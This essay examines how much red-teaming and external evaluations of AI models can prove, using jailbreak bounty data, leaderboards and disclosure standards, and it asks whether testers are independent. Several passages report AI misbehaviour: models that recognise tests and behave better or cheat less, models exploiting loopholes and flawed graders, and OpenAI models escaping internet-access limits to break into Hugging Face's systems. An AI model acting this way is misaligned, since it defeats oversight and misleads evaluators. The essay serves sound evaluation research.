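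Anthropic's best-known clean result does not rule out a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of attack. In a bounty on the prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people attacked the filters for two months without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's paper on the bounty gives an estimate of 4,720 hours of effort, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The company calibrated usage logs against the hours participants said they had worked, and it warns that this may have made the total too high, so its headline figure of 3,000 hours is the sensible one to use. Three divided by 3,000 is one per 1,000 hours, and 25 full-time workers would reach 1,000 hours in a week.

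The result of zero also depends on what counts as a jailbreak. To qualify as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports submitted met this standard on all ten questions, but nine met it on more than six. Four reports met it on the hardest question, and over 30 met it on the easiest. Anthropic thinks many of the high-scoring answers exploited its automatic grading and were less useful than they looked.

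One report did appear to succeed completely, but Anthropic traced the success to a mistake in how it had installed the filters. The mistake let a little more text through after a filter had been triggered. The company reasonably didn't count this against the filters, but it would have been just as useful as a filter flaw to a criminal who wanted the answers.

In the public demo of February 2025, four of the 339 participants succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that participants spent roughly 3,700 hours, similar to the bounty, across more than 300,000 chats. Taken at face value, that is one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 3,000-hour bounty would find no universal jailbreak about 44% of the time. Two equally strong systems could therefore easily get different results, with one broken and the other not.

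The bounty prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions and was so strict that it refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The demo used an updated, much more permissive version, and its questions covered only chemical weapons. We can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the filters and how much from luck.

All four successes came in the last two of the demo's seven days. If the demo had ended after five days, Anthropic would have had another clean result to report. It had also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have drawn more effort, but nobody can tell from a single week.

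### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports further bounties on four versions of the filters, this time with eight questions. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
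|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Final version, for everyday use | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

The previous generation used the same two-filter design as the original prototype, but with far less strict settings. With more attempts, people found four universal jailbreaks in it.

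Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic describes this as the strongest robustness of any system in the paper, which matches the observed rates, but the evidence for the ranking is thin. If the final version were exactly as weak as the two-stage one, a test of 198,000 attempts would still find at most one high-risk vulnerability about 48% of the time.

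Finding no universal jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts is even weaker evidence. Participants found four in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation of filters. At that rate, 198,000 attempts against the old filters would also have found none about a third of the time. The upper limit on the rate for the final version is one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of searching, which is looser than the limit for the original prototype. The limit is looser because Anthropic paid for fewer hours of searching, so it doesn't show that the newer filters are worse.

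Participants in the bounty made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version without finding a jailbreak that matched an unguarded model on all the questions. By the formula for attempts, this put the success rate per attempt below about 1 in 190,000. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same version, using automated tools and what Anthropic calls "substantial effort". The formula was correct, but its result applied only to the people in the bounty, and the experts were different people with better tools.

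### Why the arithmetic flatters the tester

All these limits assume that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Real attacks seldom work that way, and most of the differences make finding nothing weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests.

Many of the attempts in a test may be versions of the same few tricks. Suppose, for illustration, that 37 jailbreak prompts are variations on five tricks, and that a model which resists one version of a trick resists them all. The test then has only five independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 7.8% to 45%. Familiar prompts are also a poor sample because developers patch the exact wording of attacks that circulate widely. For this reason, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of four models.

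Their test comes unusually close to meeting the formula's assumptions. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, and ran 1,000 random combinations on each model. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

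For the two clean models, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of attacks that succeed. At that rate, about 300,000 of 100 million attacks would succeed. Timm and colleagues express the uncertainty in dollars. Finding a universal jailbreak with their random search costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They never found one for the other two models, so they could say only that the cost is more than $14,000.

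The attacker's skill greatly changes these numbers. When the same team had experts assemble 500 attacks from the same building blocks, universal jailbreaks against Grok rose from 63 in 1,000 attacks (about 6%) to 385 in 500 (77%). Against Gemini, they rose from about 2% to 46%. So p depends on the attacker as well as the model, and a clean result from weak attackers sets no limit on how often strong ones would succeed.

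Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted the experts' attacks. But Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on the target's responses. The excluded methods include an automated technique that UK AISI announced in February 2026, which produces universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". Both models are newer than that announcement, so it doesn't show that the technique would have worked on either.

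FAR.AI's team also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, an earlier model, either by random search or with experts. But OpenAI reported in May 2026 that UK AISI's red teamers had found one for cyberattack material. OpenAI may have blocked it before FAR.AI's test, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. Still, anyone who had seen only the leaderboard would have had no reason to suspect that the jailbreak had ever existed.

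A clean result for one kind of harm also doesn't show that a model resists others. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological questions in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. The developer, xAI, could truthfully have advertised that improvement, but in the other four subjects Grok 4.5 was at least as easy to break as Grok 4.3.

People who attack a system learn as they go, and a fixed list of single prompts doesn't test this. When Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies with single prompts, attack success rates ranged from about 2% for the most resistant model to 65% for the least. When the attacker could adapt over several turns of conversation, the range was 8% to 88%. Cisco sells protection against such attacks, so it gains from alarming figures, but it is hardly surprising that adaptive attacks succeed more often.

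Attackers also share what they find. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reported that 15% to 50% of successful attacks on one AI agent also worked on others. Finding a universal jailbreak may take someone 1,000 hours, but others can then copy it. A rate of finds per hour of searching doesn't account for people who copy a jailbreak, and they may well be most of the people who misuse one.

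The result of a test also depends on who does the testing. Gray Swan gives totals for public red teaming of 26 models: 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 1,179 of them achieved at least one break, so about three quarters found nothing. Many of those probably gave up quickly, and a professional firm should do better than the average volunteer. But a client that hired a few participants at random could easily have received a clean result for a system that others were breaking.

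Pay matters for similar reasons. In the bounty on the prototype, Anthropic paid as soon as an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's. The company acknowledged that people might have found stronger attacks with enough incentive. A spy agency or a criminal gang could value a jailbreak at far more than the $15,000 Anthropic offered.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) models red-teaming success as a function of the gap in ability between attacker and target, and examines at what gap human-like red teaming might become infeasible. If testers fall far behind the systems they attack, clean results could become more common partly because the testers can no longer keep up. This isn't inevitable. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who works at UK AISI, found that general ability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and attributes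 the gains in safety to engineering effort rather than greater intelligence.

Some features of a test, though, make attacks easier than they would be in real use. The bounty participants had a description of the system and, for most of the programme, could resubmit after learning which answers had met the standard. In the demo, Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have watched for people who kept setting them off and fixed holes as they appeared. These points are fair for companies that monitor their users, but not for, say, an airline that buys a chatbot and never reads the logs.

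### What rising hours-to-break are worth

A defender of time-limited testing can accept all this and reply that nobody expects perfect security. Independent laboratories rate bank vaults by how long they would hold off a burglar with good tools. Similarly, if skilled people need more hours to break each new model, that is a gain, even if they always succeed eventually.

There is good evidence that newer models can take much more effort to jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. An increase that large is hard to attribute to luck, and it would deter many people who misuse a model on impulse. But UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The British government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report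 pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported "huge strides" but also acknowledged that all of them could still be bypassed in some way.

The time testers take to break a system is more informative than a clean result because it gives an estimate of how strong the system is. A clean result from a fixed period of testing gives only a lower limit, and the client chose the length of that period. If two companies with equally weak chatbots bought one week and ten weeks of testing, the company that bought one week would be more likely to get a clean result.

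The number of hours it takes to break a model also has weaknesses as a measure. It varies a lot when testers find few breaks, and the 100 hours in Anthropic's table come from a single jailbreak. It also depends on the type of harm. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes, so a company that quotes only the first figure gives a very incomplete picture. And the number can fall without any change to the model once somebody automates the search for jailbreaks.

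Comparisons between systems are more reliable than absolute figures. Timm and colleagues found that the two weaker models were vulnerable to random and expert attacks in largely the same subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and subject. They also found that estimating the cost of a jailbreak in other ways changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models. Cheap testing can therefore show fairly reliably that one product is harder to break than another, but it is much less reliable for showing that either is hard enough to break.

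How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends mainly on how likely the testers were to find an existing flaw. Suppose a passenger who knows UK AISI's record starts out 90% sure that the airline's chatbot has a serious weakness, and that the testers had a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that the weakness exists and the testers miss it is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, and the chance that there is no such weakness is 10%. After a clean result, the passenger should therefore still be about 82% sure (45/55) that the chatbot has a serious weakness. If the testers had a 90% chance of finding it, that figure would be 47%. The airline could measure the detection rate by planting a few known flaws in a copy of the chatbot and counting how many the testers report.

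## Whether the system tested is the system people use

Testers learn only about the system they test, however hard they search. The second premise, that the system tested is the one in use, should be easier to check than the first, because somebody at the airline knows which system the testers had and which one the website runs today. Passengers don't have that information.

An AI product also has parts besides its model. The airline writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, adds filters, and connects the model to tools such as the booking database. Brundage and colleagues use "configuration drift" to mean changes in these parts that make an audit out of date, even when the model stays the same.

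### Where a test and a product come apart

The most obvious difference is the model version. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. A developer can keep training a model after handing over a snapshot, so the version customers get may be better or worse. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, limits its finding on GPT-5.5 to "the evaluated checkpoint", the saved copy of the model that Apollo tested.

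Companies also run several systems. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one, such as an internal tool with broader permissions. The airline's public chatbot might be well defended while the assistant in its call centre can open any booking.

Testers may work with the safeguards on or off. OpenAI notes that some outside cyberattack tests use lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying ability, "not how models ordinarily behave" in public. If a model can't plan an attack with its safeguards off, a jailbreak won't help the attacker much. If it refuses with its safeguards on, its safety depends on how well they hold up. A bad result with the safeguards off doesn't show that the public product would fail.

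Tools can matter as much as the model. A red team that attacked the airline's chatbot when it could only read bookings has no evidence about the version that can cancel them. The software around the model also affects what the model can do on long tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when this software condensed earlier work and kept the important parts available. Testers who left this feature out would have underestimated the model.

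The level of access determines what testers can notice. Souly and colleagues could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for the three Claude models but not for GPT-5. If a Claude model behaved well only because it suspected a test, they might have seen this in its reasoning. With GPT-5, they had to judge mostly from what it did. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company by default gives outside assessors models that are ready for the public, and it provides deeper access when a test requires it.

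Tests can miss things even within a single subject. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area didn't show how much help a model would give in others. Similarly, if the airline's testers wrote only in English, they learned little about what the chatbot does when someone asks in Portuguese for a stranger's booking.

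Real attackers can keep going after a test's time limit. UK AISI's guide allows a few days for automated tests, one to two weeks for tests with some manual work, and several weeks for full expert red teaming. For AI agents, the budget of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) matters too. OpenAI cites a UK AISI cyberattack exercise in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was not the maximum possible. Testers often lack the money or time to find that maximum. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators limited by computing costs and by the pace of new models.

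Finally, the product can change after the test. Brundage and colleagues give examples that sound trivial, such as relaxing a filter's threshold or sending some users to a different model. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". UK AISI would also retest after certain outside developments, such as the discovery of a new way around safeguards. Such a discovery makes the airline's old result less reliable even if the airline has changed nothing.

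The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the EU, advises evaluators in its *Best Practice* to match the conditions of real use as far as practical. But this guidance covers automated tests and expressly excludes red teaming.

### When the model can tell it is a test

Apollo Research (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use and adapt its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely. A model with this ability can behave differently for testers than for customers even when both use exactly the same product, so comparing versions and filters would not reveal the difference.

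Models' awareness of being tested has grown quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a November 2025 talk by Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, reported rates of 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for an experimental model. The talk also described experiments in which removing this awareness led to more covert harmful behaviour and adding it led to less.

Newer models often show signs of suspecting that they are being tested. In one 2026 test that OpenAI describes, Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developers to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, which is a good result. But in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, Apollo found signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, so a reader who saw only the scores would have been too confident in them.

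Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being tested in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The drop isn't necessarily reassuring, because the newer model may have suspected a test less often, or it may only have mentioned its suspicion less often.

Anthropic looks for unspoken awareness of being tested by examining a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit's results for the effect.

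In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other staged tasks, but cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. peralice did this small experiment in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the results hold up, a company could truthfully publish the low rate from the staged tasks and still mislead its customers.

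Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. A false description of the purpose pushed the results in the opposite direction from a true one. Models that guess the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test even if they would behave acceptably in real work. This needn't contradict peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

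A clean result is weaker evidence of safety the more often the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, that it recognises 43% of attempts, and that it never mistakes real use for a test. Then only 57 of 100 clean attempts show how it behaves in real use, and the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from 3.0% to 5.1%. If it recognises every attempt, the clean result provides no evidence about that rate.

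Some red-team tests are probably easier for a model to distinguish from real use than others. A tester who asks the airline's chatbot for a stranger's booking types much the same words as a thief would, so little in the request marks it as a test. The problem is worse when testers stage an elaborate scene to see what an agent does unprompted, because the scene may look artificial.

OpenAI has developed a partial remedy. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking real conversations with a recent model, removing identifying details, and having the new model respond in the old one's place. This makes the test prompts realistic. OpenAI says the method has already exposed blind spots in its usual tests. It probably works best for common problems, since a sample of past conversations may contain few skilled attacks and none that use a tool the old product lacked.

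### Testing only the final version

In July 2026, during internal safety testing, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not yet released the models to the public. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier.

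Apollo gives three reasons why such tests fall short. First, some of the worst risks arise when a developer uses a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might try to poison the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to an alarm. Third, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo proposes embedding evaluators in the company with the same access as employees.

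The first two reasons are hard to dispute. A test of the finished model can't prevent an accident that happens while the developer is still building it, or reveal whether anybody reads the monitoring alerts. It is less certain that embedded evaluators would have stopped the break-in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports some encouraging evidence. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. But they couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

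Apollo also stood to gain from its argument because it was already working towards becoming an embedded evaluator. In November it announced a four-month pilot inside OpenAI.

How much the argument matters depends on the claim. If OpenAI says that it develops its models safely, a test of the final version leaves out most of what the claim covers. But the testers should attack the finished product if the airline says that its chatbot won't reveal bookings, because the airline didn't train the model and its passengers never use the earlier versions.

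Tests of a final version are also feasible, since testers can do them remotely through a programming interface. Embedded evaluators see more trade secrets and take up more of the staff's time, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge.

The results can also be compared. METR estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete at a given level of reliability, measuring length by the time a person would need. It uses shared tasks and scoring, and it retested models after expanding the set of tasks and changing its software. Two companies' procedures for handling an alarm would be much harder to compare.

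The tests catch real flaws, including the universal jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5. They can also correct flattering or alarming numbers. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting loopholes. When those completions no longer counted, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Like UK AISI, the Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a developer's own safety work but don't replace it. UK AISI goes further and considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

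### What a report should disclose, and what reports leave out

A reader can judge how far a test and a product differ only if the report describes the test. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outsiders who test a leading model as an agent to disclose six things: the claim, the task content, the tested system, the budget, the methods used to elicit the behaviour, and the validity checks. The claim may concern how systems compare, the estimated limit of a system's ability, or its safeguards. For validity, testers should check for refusals, loopholes, leaked answers, evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, and report whether any of these changed the score.

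Testers should decide what they want to claim before they design a test, because the claim determines the right set-up. To compare two models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To show that safeguards would stop an expert, they should build the strongest credible attack an expert could mount. OpenAI says that testing with only simple prompts supports only a narrower claim about simple prompts.

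The list would expose most of the gaps described above, but OpenAI allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. The playbook also doesn't settle how to test a model's tendency to misbehave, which is where evaluation awareness does the most harm. Evaluators also aren't asked to say when their result will be out of date.

The *Audit Cards* checklist includes "obsolescence criteria", the changes after which nobody should rely on the result, such as substantial retraining or a new use for the product. For the same study, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 published reports from October 2023 to February 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. For each topic, a report got 2 points for full coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none.

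| Topic | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the company chose and paid the evaluators | 0.15 |

The overall average score was 0.86. On access and resources, 13 of the 20 reports scored zero and none scored 2. On selection and payment, 17 scored zero. Twelve gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Quality varied even within Google DeepMind, where four documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

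The scores measure how much a report disclosed, so a careful test with a terse report would score low. The researchers chose the sample by hand, and it predates OpenAI's playbook by more than a year. Still, a reader of most of these reports would have known roughly what the evaluators tested, but not what they were allowed to see or how much time they had.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that every audit of a leading developer should state how much confidence it justifies, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors take less on trust at higher levels. The table adapts the paper's example conclusion for each level into a statement a company might make.

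| Level | Time and access | What the company could say | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; a programming interface, several model versions, some internal information | "In three weeks of testing through the interface, auditors saw no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack." | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed systems; staff who don't follow written policy |
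| 2: Moderate | Months at least; partial access to internals, safety documents, staff interviews | "Auditors repeated our own ability tests and confirmed that we followed our release rules this time." | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Several years; full access to every model and the authority to examine anything | "Auditors see all our major training runs and releases, and we have no hidden runs above the agreed size." | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
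| 4: Very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | "Hardware checks and secure logs confirm that we kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat." | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Auditors first properly check the second premise at level 2, where they verify that the system they examine is the one the company has deployed. At level 1 they largely rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless describe level 1 as the peak of practice at the time, and say that its conclusions have "a short half-life". A two-week engagement with only a customer account, like the airline's, would not meet even level 1.

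The scale's top two levels are still only goals. Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

They would also make certificates expire. Each would name the model version, safety settings and type of deployment it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. Other industries do something similar, but developers update AI systems far more often, and people don't yet agree on how big a change has to be to count as material.

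### One inflated claim, rewritten

None of this requires an airline to buy a multi-year audit. It can simply say what its testers did. Suppose that its website currently reads: "Independent experts have red-teamed our chatbot, so your bookings are safe." With invented details, a bounded version might read:

> From 2 to 13 March 2026, two outside testers spent 160 hours attacking version 4.1 of our chatbot, with the same filters and tools as on our website. Writing in English from ordinary customer accounts, they tried to see or change other passengers' bookings. They found two ways to see a booking and none to change one. We fixed both flaws in version 4.2, released on 20 March. The testers tried the same two attacks again and both failed, but they did not repeat the full search.

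Each detail prevents a particular misunderstanding.

| If the airline drops | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The dates | A test from two years ago passes for a recent one |
| The version, filters and tools | The airline can replace the model or add a tool and keep the sentence |
| The access | Readers may think the claim covers a thief with a staff login |
| The harms and the language | "Nobody changed a booking" grows into "safe", which would include bad refund advice and attacks in Portuguese |
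| The hours | An afternoon's work looks the same as a month's, and nobody can estimate how common missed flaws might be |
| The findings | A test that exposed two leaks reads like a clean result |
| The fixes | Passengers can't tell whether the leaks are still open |

The airline can put a short sentence on its home page and link to the full paragraph, which a marketing department might think is too long for anyone to read. The paragraph is also of little help to attackers. It leaves out how the two attacks worked, so a thief learns little except that someone has fixed two vulnerabilities.

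The airline will most want to cut the last sentence of the rewritten claim. The airline replaced the system that the testers had spent 160 hours attacking when it fixed the two flaws.

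## Who pays the testers and what else they sell

Even a thorough search of the right system does little for passengers if the testers soften their findings. So the step from "passed" to "safe" needs a third premise, that the testers were free to report bad results. Their independence depends on practical arrangements, and a customer can ask the airline about each of them, even though nobody can inspect a tester's motives.

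| Part of independence | What to ask | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Who picked the testers? | The manager whose product launch depends on the result |
| Payment | Whose money is it? | The airline's, and it makes up most of the testing firm's income |
| Terms of payment | Does the fee depend on the findings? | The testers get a bonus if the chatbot passes |
| Repeat business | Who awards the next contract? | The same manager, next month |
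| Access | Who can cut the testers off? | The airline, at any time and for any reason |
| Ownership | Who has a stake in the testing firm, and what shares do the testers hold? | The company that supplies the airline's model owns the firm |
| Other products | What else does the firm sell? | A filter that would fix whatever it finds |

Of these, the hope of repeat business is probably the easiest to underrate, because no contract mentions it. Suppose a firm charges $50,000 per engagement and a satisfied client has an 80% chance of renewing each time. The firm can then expect 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or four, further engagements. If a harsh report permanently lowers the chance of renewal to 50%, it can expect only one. The harsh report costs the firm $150,000 in expected fees, three times what it earned for the test, although nobody offered it a cent for a good result. (The figures are invented.)

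A tester can also be more independent in some ways than in others. METR, for example, is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading developers, so its salaries don't depend on the companies it assesses. But it does depend on those developers for access to their models and for "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the models for its tests and other work.

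In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat this second kind of dependence as seriously as the first. When they code who controls an evaluation's resources, they count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own, but count a provider's credits only in part because the provider can withdraw them. They say researchers face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might cost them future access. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. That result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to keep testing. The weakness is still real, because the freedom to publish is of little use to testers who lose access for good after using it once.

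Developers change how much access they give assessors. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to embed evaluators with employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November fall short of this pledge, though he thinks OpenAI picked good partners. An assessor that hopes a pilot will lead to deeper access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

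### Selling the attack and the defence

A tester working for a developer has reason to be lenient, while a company that sells protection has reason to be harsh, because frightening results help it sell that protection.

*Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang's (2026) report for Cisco on its test of 15 closed models, is subtitled "How Frontier Closed Models Collapse Under Iterative Pressure". Some models did collapse, including one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, which gave in to 88% of attacks that adapted over several turns. But "collapse" is a poor description of the eight models that gave in to fewer than 17%. Amazon's three models resisted these attacks better than they had resisted single prompts.

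The set-up also favoured high numbers. Cisco's researchers chose prompts partly for their high success rates, and they tested bare models without the filters and instructions that a company would normally add. Conley and Chang disclose both choices and warn that the rates do not estimate how often such failures happen in practice. They advise buyers to demand results for both kinds of attack or to commission independent multi-turn tests before deployment. Cisco sells AI Defense, a product line that includes automated model testing and filters to block attacks.

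None of this makes the results wrong, and a bias towards alarm is easier to catch than a bias towards reassurance. Anyone can try a prompt that a vendor publishes as having broken a model, but there is nothing to repeat if a friendly tester stopped early or never tried the attack most likely to work. A reader should therefore ask a seller of defences for its attacks and its definition of failure, and ask a developer's hired testers for their hours and methods. Results that go against a firm's interest deserve some credit, such as Cisco's finding that the best model in its sample resisted 92% of multi-turn attacks.

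Some smaller testers also sell safety products. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out how outside evaluators should test developers' safety claims, and it appears on a website whose banner advertises Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product. Evidence that AI models scheme would presumably help Apollo sell Watcher. Testing and monitoring require the same expertise, so it is natural for one organization to do both, but a report on scheming should mention that the tester also sells a monitor.

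### Testers with new owners

Several specialist testers have lost their separate ownership since 2024, mostly to companies that sell security products.

| Tester | Buyer | Buyer's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 |
| SPLX | Zscaler | November 2025 |
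| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 |

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo differs from the other purchases because Promptfoo tests OpenAI's models. Promptfoo's unflattering scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both predate the deal, so the deal is no reason to doubt them. It would be a reason to doubt a new Promptfoo comparison of Claude with GPT, since OpenAI would own the company making the comparison. Promptfoo's core software is open source, which gives some protection because sceptical readers can run the same probes, though they would still want to know who chose them.

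A minority stake raises a similar but milder problem. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that a competitor of OpenAI may therefore hold shares in one of OpenAI's assessors. The public announcements don't state whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and there is no sign that it has tried to influence the work. OpenAI also chose Goodfire after the investment was public. Still, readers of the assessment should know about the investment, because a competitor with a stake in Goodfire would gain if Goodfire embarrassed OpenAI.

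### Haize Labs, between two developers

Leonard Tang, who runs the red-teaming start-up Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that nobody should take the leading labs at their word about safety, and that models need a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". In the same article, *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, he said that OpenAI had paid Haize Labs for its work on GPT-4o and that Anthropic was a customer.

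Haize Labs has also been more than an outside examiner for Anthropic. Tang and a Haize colleague, Nimit Kalra, are co-authors of Anthropic's 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that bounty hunters attacked for two months without finding a universal jailbreak. Co-authorship is a normal way to credit contributors, and it at least discloses the relationship publicly. It doesn't suggest that anyone distorted the results. The clean result came from the bounty's participants, and the paper also reported the filters' faults.

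Haize Labs can't provide a second opinion on Anthropic's result for those filters. Its staff have put their names to the claim, so they have a professional interest in its holding up. The firm may be quite independent when it tests a different product, and having two rival developers as customers makes it less dependent on either. But a firm that both developers pay isn't totally divorced from conflicts of interest, which is Tang's own standard, and hardly any commercial tester could meet it.

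### What happened when Gujarat's factories stopped choosing their auditors

There is no good experiment on how much such conflicts distort reports in AI red teaming, but there is one in pollution auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required certain factories to have their emissions audited, and the factories chose and paid the auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly selected group of factories. They reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

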